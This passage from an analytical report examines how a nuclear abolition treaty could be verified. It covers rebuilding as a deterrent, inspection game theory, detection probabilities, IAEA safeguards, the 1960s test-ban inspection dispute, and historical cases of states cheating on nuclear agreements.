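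This might work because reconstitution reduces *h*, the term in the confidence formula for the harm to a country that disarms while its rival cheats. If the country can rebuild quickly and *h* falls from 50 to 5, the confidence it needs falls from 96 per cent to 71 per cent, and it has much less reason to seek insurance against its rival's cheating. An ambitious cheater would also gain less. In a later book, excerpted in Mike the Mad Biologist's *Sunday Sermon* (2007), Schell likewise called the surviving knowledge as much a source of reassurance as of danger.

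Some supporters of abolition, such as Bollfrass, would rather rely on a swift conventional response to cheating. That could work against a small state. But Schell, in *The Power of Abolition*, conceded that if Russia were the violator, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm with nuclear weapons. His system therefore depends almost entirely on rebuilding nuclear weapons when great powers are involved.

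Waltz thought that only finished weapons could deter anyone, not the factory that makes them. He worried that an aggressor could seize some territory before the victim had rebuilt its weapons, and that the victim would then have to threaten nuclear war to get it back.

A more basic difficulty, according to Ford, is that the threat to rebuild deters a state that wants a nuclear monopoly but does much less to deter one that wants nuclear weapons because its neighbour has a stronger army. Such a state might rather see everyone rearm than stay at its neighbour's mercy. The threat is therefore least effective against these states, which have the most to gain from cheating.

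### Equal speeds and protected factories

Rebuilding can deter an open breakout only if countries can do it at about the same speed. Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores a year than the United States, according to work that Ford cites, because it continually remanufactures its warheads while the United States maintains the ones it has already built. Legislatures, pressure groups and safety rules might also slow a democracy down. An agreement could try to impose common technical standards, but warhead designs are among states' most closely guarded secrets. Each country would also have a reason to develop designs that it could assemble faster, so an arms race could continue even after the weapons were gone.

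Nobody knows how long rebuilding would take. In 1984 a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that Schell hoped countries could rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, who had reviewed Schell's book there, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of all its weapons. American experience partly supports him. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped making plutonium cores in 1989. The Los Alamos laboratory delivered its first replacement in 2003, and its first core to pass the government's quality review came in 2007. When the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret warhead material, it found that it had kept few records of how to make the material and that nearly all the experts had left. The new version was not approved until 2008, about eight years after planning began.

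Those delays involved sophisticated warheads, modern safety rules and no great urgency. A government in a hurry might settle for a cruder bomb. It could also keep much more than blueprints. Michael Mazarr, who edited a 1997 book on "virtual" arsenals, described one in which countries would store missiles, warheads and bomb material separately and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. This arrangement would address Zuckerman's point, but it leaves little difference between obeying the agreement and breaking it. Inspectors would also struggle to tell a routine drill from actual rearmament.

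The factories would also have to survive an attack. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz believe that deep tunnels could protect them. Ford doubts that this would be enough, because a country would have to protect everything it needs to produce a usable weapon. To stop a missile on a submarine at sea, an enemy has to find and destroy the submarine. But if the warhead is in storage, the missile is disassembled and the submarine is in port, the enemy can attack any of them, or the roads between them. Inspection makes this worse, because rivals can use the information that proves a country's facilities are legal to target them. Mazarr himself was unsure that anyone could resolve this conflict between verification and survival.

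### How long a head start, and how much is it worth?

If all countries can rebuild equally fast, none can gain a long head start by rebuilding openly, but one that has hidden warheads can. Suppose that every country needs eight weeks to rebuild. If one begins openly and the others notice after a week, it leads by a week. If it has hidden finished warheads since it signed the treaty, the others need eight weeks to catch up after it reveals them.

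The value of those weeks depends heavily on whether the cheater can use them to stop its rivals from rebuilding. In the table below, a disarmed country loses 50 if the cheater destroys its ability to rebuild, but only 2 if it rebuilds. A country that takes out insurance it turns out not to need still loses 2.

| Chance that the cheater destroys the ability to rebuild | Average harm (*h*) | Confidence needed to disarm |
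|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 6.8 | 77% |
| 25% | 14 | 88% |
| 50% | 26 | 93% |
| 100% | 50 | 96% |

Partly protecting factories helps little. Cutting the chance that they are destroyed from 100% to 50% lowers the required confidence by only three percentage points, and most of the improvement comes from cutting that chance from 25% to zero.

Schelling's account therefore holds only if the leading state has enough time to find and hit its rivals' factories, or to frighten those rivals into surrender, and is willing to do so. A few weeks might be enough if war had already begun and the rival had few facilities. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that governments would plan to fire weapons as fast as they assembled them, but Ford could not see why he was so confident.

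Schell's account works only if those weeks pass without disaster, because the factories survive, the defences hold or a handful of bombs cannot win much. Nuclear coercion has a weak record, which supports the third possibility. But anyone who relies on that record has to explain why a cheater should fear the bombs that its victims would build in reply. One possible explanation is that nuclear weapons are much better for self-defence than for conquest.

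Ford thought an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons that relied on countries' ability to rebuild them would be unstable, but might be the least bad option, since dozens of countries could build nuclear weapons whether or not anyone planned for it. He considered relying on this ability more useful while some weapons remain. The United States has already cut its reserve of warheads partly because it expected that factories could replace them, and a country with a surviving arsenal can take longer to rebuild.

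Schelling suggested that rivals might stop a rearmament race by agreeing to rearm together. Each would build a small arsenal, monitored by the inspectors who had been checking that it had none. The rivals would have to agree before any of them had a lead that it thought worth using.

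## How much inspection makes cheating unattractive?

Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to find it. They only need to raise *p*, the probability of detection in time, above the break-even value *p*\*. Under a zero agreement, that value was 90 per cent in the first illustration and 63 per cent for a state that valued a nuclear monopoly at 20 instead of 100. The amount of inspection needed to exceed these values depends on how the state reacts to being watched, how long it has to hide the cheating, and how quickly others can respond.

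### The inspection game

Melvin Dresher, who had helped to devise the prisoner's dilemma, proposed the first inspection game. He wanted to analyse how to check for violations of arms control treaties, and Michael Maschler then treated the problem more generally, according to *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis). *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how later theorists applied the same mathematics to auditing and pollution control. An inspector would most like to deter violations, and otherwise to detect them as surely and as soon as possible, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

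In a simple version, the inspector either looks or stays at home, and the state either complies or cheats. Neither sees the other's choice first, and an inspector who looks always finds a violation. The state gains 20 from successful cheating, pays 1 to possess the weapons and loses 10 if caught. The inspector loses 1 by looking, 50 by missing a violation, and 10 in all by finding one, since even a discovered violation causes a crisis. The state's payoff comes first in each cell:

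| | Inspector looks | Inspector stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| State cheats | −11, −10 | 19, −50 |

No fixed pair of choices by the state and the inspector is stable. If the state always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting. The state would then start to cheat, the inspector would start inspecting, and the state would go back to complying. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, both have to be unpredictable.

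If the inspector looks with probability *x*, cheating yields −11*x* + 19(1 − *x*) on average. This equals zero, the payoff from complying, when *x* is 19/30, or 63 per cent. At this probability, which is *p*\* again, the state is indifferent between cheating and complying. If the inspector looked more often, the state would never cheat, so the inspector would have a reason to cut back. If it looked less often, the state would always cheat, and the inspector would do better to look every time.

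The state's behaviour must also leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If the state cheats with probability *y*, the inspector's expected loss is 1 + 9*y* from inspecting and 50*y* from not inspecting. These are equal when *y* is 1/41, so the state cheats about 2.4 per cent of the time.

Harsher punishment does not change the 2.4 per cent rate of cheating. If the loss from being caught rises from 10 to 30, the inspector cuts inspections to 38 per cent of the time, at which point the state again expects to do equally well by cheating or complying. Halving the cost of a visit, however, halves the rate of cheating.

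Maschler found that an inspector does better by committing itself in advance. If it makes a binding announcement that it will inspect 64 per cent of the time, cheating yields slightly less than zero, so the state always complies, and the inspector's average loss falls from about 1.2 to 0.64. A treaty that fixes a schedule of inspections can serve as this kind of commitment, provided that governments keep funding the inspections after years in which they find nothing.

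A fixed quota creates a different problem, which Dresher's original game models. Suppose that a treaty allows one visit a year and the state could cheat in either half of the year. The state will wait for the second half if inspectors always visit in the first, and cheat at once if they always wait. Suppose also that inspectors gain 1 for catching a violation, lose 1 for missing one and get 0 if there is none, and that the state's payoffs are the reverse. Their best plan is then to visit in the first half with a probability of one third. The plan favours waiting because the state can cheat without being caught once inspectors have used their only visit.

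### Detection over time

A state that builds weapons in secret has to avoid discovery month after month. If it has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each month, and the months are independent, the chance that it stays hidden for *m* months is 0.9ᵐ, and the chance that it is discovered in that time is 1 − 0.9ᵐ.

| Months | 10% chance each month | 1% chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
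| 12 | 72% | 11% |
| 22 | 90% | 20% |

Mediocre monitoring can thus deter a slow project. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of detecting it each month, their cumulative chance passes the 63 per cent mark in the tenth month. A state that kept back finished warheads would be much harder to catch, because it would need no factory and few staff. If its risk of discovery were 1 per cent a month, the cumulative chance would take 19 years to reach 90 per cent.

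Only discoveries that leave time for a response count towards *p*. If a project takes a year and other countries need three months to stop it, they have to find it in the first nine months. Their chance of doing so is 61 per cent, compared with 72 per cent over the full year, so a state with a *p*\* of 63 per cent would cheat.

The assumption that months are independent also overstates the inspectors' chances. If they miss a site in January, they may well miss it again in June. Suppose there is an even chance that the site is somewhere they will never look, and otherwise a 20 per cent chance each month that they find it. The risk in the first month is still 10 per cent. But the total chance of discovery can never exceed 50 per cent, and after 22 months it is already just under that.

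### False alarms

Inspectors can also suspect a state that has done nothing wrong. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir treat inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, where an inspector with the same evidence can miss fewer violations only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa.

Underground nuclear tests shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes a scientific estimate that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a deep explosion of about five kilotons. Suppose there are 100 such earthquakes every year and one secret test every ten years, and a new method raises the alarm for 90 per cent of tests and only 5 per cent of these earthquakes. Over ten years it would produce, on average, 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so about 98 per cent of its alarms would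 be false.

If other countries punished a state after every alarm, complying would be worth less. Let *f* be the chance that a state which complies is punished anyway. Complying then yields −*fL* instead of zero, and the break-even probability becomes

*p*\* = (*G* − *c* + *fL*) / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* at 20, *c* at 1 and *L* at 10, a 20 per cent risk of false punishment raises *p*\* from 63 to 70 per cent. The usual remedy is to treat an alarm as grounds for a visit and to punish only if inspectors find a violation during that visit.

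### How much material, and how soon?

Governments turn these probabilities into working standards by deciding which undetected violations they can tolerate. In March 1963 Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told senators what an effective ban on nuclear tests would require (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). Verification had to deter violations, though he thought no system could be foolproof. Any violation that escaped detection had to be too small to affect the military balance substantially. The United States also had to stay ready in case Moscow abandoned the treaty. Nitze's later standard for effective verification combined the size of a violation with a deadline for detecting it.

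The IAEA puts numbers on both. Alongside its significant quantities it has timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect that this much material has gone missing:

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
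| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines reflect how much work remains before the material could go into a weapon. A state has to extract plutonium from spent fuel chemically, or enrich low-enriched uranium further. The agency defines conversion time as the time needed to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates one to three months for spent fuel, but only seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal.

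In the last case, a state could have its metal parts ready weeks before inspectors were due to notice the loss. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes a definition of conversion time that excludes transporting the material and assembling the device, so the state would still need more time to finish the bomb. But other governments would also need time to confirm the finding and agree on a response. For this material, inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still report the loss when the bomb might already be finished.

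The IAEA says absolute assurance is impossible. It expects better detection to deter more strongly, but says the level of deterrence essentially can't be quantified, so nobody can work out *p* for a real country from an inspection schedule.

A standard of one bomb's worth of material would be very hard to apply to former nuclear powers. If a country had made 100 tonnes of plutonium for weapons and could account for 99 per cent of it, the missing tonne would be 125 significant quantities. The gap might be due to waste, bad record-keeping or a hidden arsenal.

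### Three inspections or seven

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests, and much of the argument was about how many inspections were enough. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect underground explosions there but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted to send teams to the sites of some suspicious tremors.

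American demands for on-site inspections in the Soviet Union fell steadily, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In the early 1960s the standard figure was 20 inspections a year, which would have sampled a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. U.S. officials later treated eight to ten as enough to deter cheating. By early 1963 they were asking for seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

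Khrushchev seems to have thought he was accepting an American proposal. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had informally discussed the number of visits with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing Washington would settle for two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev to correct the impression.

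Better seismology explains part of the American retreat. Rusk told the senators that a new estimate had cut the number of Soviet earthquakes of a given size by more than half, leaving fewer events to check. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US disarmament agency, described an exercise in which his staff went through about 170 suspicious events from an average year. They could set aside some, such as those under the sea or too deep for an explosion, but between 30 and 40 still worried them.

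Those figures allow a rough comparison of the two offers. Suppose there were 35 worrying events in a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit to the site of a test always exposed it. A single secret test would have a 9 per cent chance of discovery with three inspections and a 20 per cent chance with seven. If five of the 35 events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 38 per cent with three inspections and 70 per cent with seven.

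Real inspectors would do better than chance by choosing the most suspicious events. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) pointed out that a tremor in a region with few earthquakes would be highly suspicious. But inspectors might also do worse, because a team might have to search 40 to 80 square miles and could miss the site.

Whether three inspections would have been enough depends on how much a country could gain from secret tests. Rusk reported that Kennedy and his chief advisers did not expect undetected tests to change the military balance significantly. If they were right, even a low risk of discovery might have deterred cheating. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the United States needed an energetic test programme to stay ahead in nuclear weapons technology, which implies that secret tests offered a much larger gain and that deterring them would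 take more inspections. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept, not as figures supplied by seismologists.

Rusk thought the number was the wrong place to start. He told the senators that even a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the arrangements were poor. Washington wanted to settle who would choose which events to inspect, how large the teams would be and how long they could search. Moscow held to its two or three inspections and would not discuss the rest. In April 1963 the press reported a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, Papers Past). This averages just over four a year, but a pooled quota would have eased Dresher's problem, since inspectors could save visits and Moscow could not count on the quota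 running out each autumn.

The two sides also needed inspections to different degrees. Rusk conceded that the Soviet Union could probably satisfy itself about American behaviour without any, because secret testing would be extremely difficult in so open a country. Moscow therefore saw inspection as a one-sided concession. Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that the West was trying to bring in spies. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

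In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections a year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then gave up on banning underground tests and, on 5 August, signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all other nuclear tests. Both superpowers went on testing underground. The Arms Control Association notes that a ban on atmospheric tests did not need inspections to detect cheating. The *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, written two years before the treaty, gives an American expert panel's estimate that the US detection network had a 60 to 90 per cent chance of identifying a surface explosion of five kilotons or more in the Soviet Union or China. At 60 per cent each, and if the chances were independent, the chance of missing all three of three such tests would have been about 6 per cent.

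### Inspections that help an attacker

Khrushchev's worry about what inspectors might see is central to the most developed theory of why states so seldom limit their weapons, which Coe and Vaynman (2019) set out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could save much of that by agreeing to arm less. Fear of cheating seems an obvious reason why they do not, but a state that meant to comply could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked. Coe and Vaynman therefore ask why states refuse to allow this.

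The model has two states, A and B, that bargain over a dispute in repeated rounds. B could arm, and A wants to prevent it. In each round, A either takes some costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to invest secretly in arms. An investment succeeds in any one round with probability *λ*, and if it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. Opening up raises *τ*, but it may also show A how to fight B more effectively.

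Under an agreement, B does not arm and A gives it better terms in return. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by avoiding arms and conflict, all of which A could use to reward B. *G* is now what B gains from new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and *c* is the cost of each attempt. Leaving aside the model's small discount for later rounds, B can be kept from cheating if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *c*.

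The right side is the average profit from one secret attempt. The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that the attempt becomes known, either because it succeeds or because A detects it.

Suppose *λ* is 10 per cent, *S* is 20 and *c* is 1. A then needs at least an 11 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt in each round if *G* is 50, and at least a 67 per cent chance if *G* is 150. Coe and Vaynman likewise conclude that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

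They call that minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which A would learn so much that it would rather attack B or start an arms race than keep the agreement. If the maximum in the example were 40 per cent, the two states could agree when *G* was 50 but not when it was 150. If monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, there would be no maximum, and the model predicts that states would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

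Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded increasingly intrusive inspections of Iraq while also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. A thorough inspection had to cover both, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the United States invaded in 2003.

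Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count without inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and only inspection would have revealed it. Britain refused inspection, partly because it would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", its dangerously low military stores.

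In the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964 because it needed inspections that neither side really wanted. The SALT I agreements, which covered similar weapons, succeeded in 1972 after satellites made it possible to count launchers from space. Coe and Vaynman note that negotiators even switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers because satellites could see the launchers.

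The INF Treaty needed inspectors because mobile missiles could evade satellites. The United States first proposed access to any site at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The two sides eventually agreed on an x-ray sensor for the Soviet missile plant. With it, inspectors could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without opening the container.

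These cases are good evidence that the trade-off has blocked agreements, but they show less clearly how often it was the main cause. Coe and Vaynman judge its severity largely from what officials believed, and beliefs can change for political reasons. The Soviet military's secrets were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but the design of the inspections had changed, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government had decided that its generals were mostly hiding incompetence.

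A comparison of 31 agreements also suggests that politics affects how strict verification is. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored each agreement's verification from 0 to 100, using measures such as how far inspectors could go and whether a state could refuse them. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. The INF Treaty scored 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention only 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions more to the politics of each negotiation than to the danger of the weapons. However, they chose the weights behind the scores and did not measure how much military information each treaty exposed, so the trade-off between inspection and military secrecy could be part of what they call politics.

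States can sometimes ease the trade-off by using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party is complying. Both sides then have to trust that the inspector is honest and that the other side has not infiltrated the inspection team, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

The model also overestimates what total openness would reveal. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspectors who could go anywhere at any time without notice would be certain to detect a state that was arming. This is plausible for shipyards, missile plants and enrichment halls, but much less so for a few warheads that a state built before the agreement and never declared, because the inspectors would still have to know where to look.

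## Have states cheated on nuclear agreements, and were they caught?

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret bomb programme, partly in neighbouring buildings it had not declared. Other states have also cheated on nuclear agreements, and some went undetected for even longer.

| State | What the agreement forbade | What the state did | How others found out | How long it took | Result |
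|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Undeclared nuclear material and any bomb programme (NPT) | Built enrichment plants and worked on a bomb | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 | About 10 years | No weapon |
| North Korea | The same | Extracted more plutonium than it declared | IAEA samples and satellite images, 1992 | About 3 years | First test in 2006, after leaving the NPT |
| Iran | The same | Ran secret uranium experiments until the early 2000s | Intelligence tips, then IAEA samples | More than 15 years | No known weapon |
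| Soviet Union | Early-warning radars inland (ABM Treaty) | Built one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia | American satellites, 1983 | A few years | Never finished |
| Russia | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km (INF Treaty) | Developed and tested one | American intelligence | About 5 years | Deployed |

### How the cheating came to light

American intelligence knew about some of Iraq's secret sites well before the inspectors did. A fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was producing large amounts of refined uranium ore. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the United States knew this and bombed the plant on the third night of the 1991 Gulf War, but the IAEA did not know. Kelley was later a deputy leader of the inspections in Iraq. The IAEA recalls that it had seen years of press speculation but no hard information, and that national sources held what little other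 information existed.

After losing the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept inspectors who could go anywhere and question anyone. According to FAS, an American research group, Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, still left out its enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat and the sites where it was developing a weapon. That September, inspectors raided two office buildings before dawn and found progress reports on the bomb.

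Four years of the most intrusive inspections any defeated country had faced since 1945 still did not uncover the details of an important Iraqi plan. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had planned to make a bomb quickly from reactor fuel that the IAEA was regularly checking. It gave up the plan, Baker reports, because coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed. Inspectors learned the details only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapon programme, defected to Jordan and Iraq handed over documents it had been withholding.

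North Korea was caught much faster. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the dust. Plutonium produces americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium showed roughly when North Korea had purified each batch. The samples pointed to several batches over about three years. American satellite images also revealed two waste sites that North Korea had not declared.

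When the IAEA asked to inspect the waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found the discrepancy 14 years before that test, yet nobody stopped the programme. A high chance of discovery therefore does not guarantee a high *p*, the chance of detection in time.

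Iran's secret uranium experiments took far longer to establish. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors took samples at several sites that Iran had never declared and found particles of processed uranium. When Baker reviewed the case, it was still unclear how old the work was. A May 2025 report by the agency largely settled this. According to The Algemeiner's *Damning IAEA Report Spells Out Past Secret Nuclear Activities in Iran*, the report concluded that three of the sites had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear program" that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors therefore collected the physical evidence more than 15 years after the work ended.

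The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 by building a large radar inland, near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty limited missile defences and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because an inland radar could help to guide defensive missiles. The radar was much too big to hide, and American satellites spotted it in 1983, while it was still under construction. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and the next month it publicly admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

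Russia disguised its missile more cleverly. The INF Treaty allowed each side to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. American officials said in 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

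Baker estimates that the United States first accused Russia about five years after development of the missile began and two years before Russia finished testing it. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. He tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, because it probably exposed the violation before Russia had gained a substantial advantage. This is a fair use of Nitze's test, because Russia needed large numbers of the missile. A five-year delay would be much more serious if the hidden weapons were the only nuclear weapons in the world.

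National intelligence agencies mattered in all five cases. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria. The IAEA investigated Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq was the exception, because the UN Security Council had given inspectors special powers after the war. Baker found no case that began mainly with the IAEA's routine work.

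Relying on intelligence agencies is also risky because they can accuse a country that has stopped cheating. By 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme left, according to Kelley, but the United States invaded anyway. Inspectors made mistakes too. Some samples from Iraq were contaminated with uranium from other samples at the IAEA, which led to false accusations. Such accusations give countries less reason to comply.

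### How reliable have the inspection systems been?

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. For each kind, he found that the strongest widely used system had no known major failures, but some weaker, earlier systems had failed.

The clearest failures occurred under the IAEA's standard agreements from the 1970s, which concentrated on sites that states had declared. The agreements worked well at those sites. Baker found no attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared site, although Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities elsewhere, which the safeguards did not detect.

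Experts whom Baker cites give several reasons for this gap. Negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants, and that most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry by themselves. They also expected governments to reject inspectors with wide access, and the IAEA had no good way to search for hidden sites anyway.

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets it ask about many more activities and visit many more places, often at a day's notice. Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under one. But he knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued nuclear weapons while under one, so the Protocol has hardly been tested. Inspectors can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether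 there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had both an Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The Russian missile is the only serious secret violation that either side has alleged under the INF Treaty, START I or New START, the three American–Russian treaties with extensive inspections. Satellites and other intelligence detected it. The case offers little evidence about how well inspections work, because those under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. For test bans, Baker notes that the international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

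Evidence that has emerged since 2023 does not overturn his findings, but it makes them less reassuring. The Iranian experiments that the IAEA described in 2025 took place before Iran first applied the Additional Protocol. They count as another failure of the older safeguards and a late success for the Protocol, which helped inspectors find the traces.

Monitoring has since become much weaker in Iran and Russia. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. When Israel began bombing its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had been measuring this stock, but they could not check where it was for the rest of the year. American and Russian inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.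 By early 2025 the US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads, though it thought any excess was small.

### Violations that nobody knows about

"No known major failure" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because undiscovered violations can't be counted. Suppose ten states cheat. Inspectors catch four, defectors or new governments later reveal two more, and the other four are never exposed. The inspectors would appear to have caught 67 per cent of the cheats (four of six), but they actually caught 40 per cent. If nobody had revealed the other two, the inspectors would appear to have caught every cheat.

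Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part I*, argues that a secret plant would probably be found fairly quickly, because "every covert weapons program to date" has been. The argument is circular, since nobody could list a programme that had stayed secret.

The number of known attempts is also very small. A system with only a 50 per cent chance of catching each cheater would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching the first three. A system would have to catch 29 cheaters in a row before an observer could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least nine out of ten.

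Baker accepts that the public would not know about well-kept secrets, but gives two reasons to think there are few. States usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, and both require other countries to know about the weapons. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened to varying degrees in South Africa and Libya.

His first reason would be much weaker under a zero agreement. A government that kept a few warheads in case its rivals had done the same would want to hide them until an emergency. The record is therefore probably better evidence about states trying to become nuclear powers than about nuclear powers pretending to have disarmed.

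### Checking South Africa's uranium

South Africa is the closest example of a nuclear power that disarmed and then let inspectors check its past production. By the time it signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991, it had taken its bombs apart and melted down the uranium. It declared the uranium but did not say what it had been for, and the agreement did not require it to.

The IAEA then had to judge whether the declaration was complete. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant does not create it, but concentrates it in one stream and leaves the rest in depleted uranium. Inspectors can therefore check whether

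uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

A small error in measuring the depleted uranium can hide the diversion of enough uranium-235 for a bomb. If a plant has produced 100 tonnes of depleted uranium, and its records give the uranium-235 content as 0.30 per cent when the true figure is 0.27 per cent, then 30 kilograms of uranium-235 are missing, which is enough for a bomb by the IAEA's standard.

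South Africa's records had this weakness. Managers at the pilot plant, which made the bomb material, had measured the enriched uranium to the standards of the time, but they saw little financial value in the depleted uranium and had no formal programme for checking its measurement. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both enrichment plants but found no evidence that the declared inventory was incomplete.

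The team also visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. It saw a metal building, which officials said the air force used for storage and as a workshop, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. No nuclear tests had taken place there, but in the 1970s South Africa had prepared two shafts for them. President de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme in March 1993, six months after the report.

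Inspectors then got much more help. They made four further visits after the 1992 report and examined thousands of operating records, including technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the pilot plant, which greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced. This is good evidence that South Africa told the truth, but it does not prove that every kilogram was accounted for.

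Some gaps in the evidence were permanent. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium it supplied to the weapons programme, or of how it dismantled its demonstration device. It had also destroyed most of the classified documents before it told anyone about the bombs. Inspectors recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and components, because they could help someone else build a weapon, and destroying the archive records after another three months.

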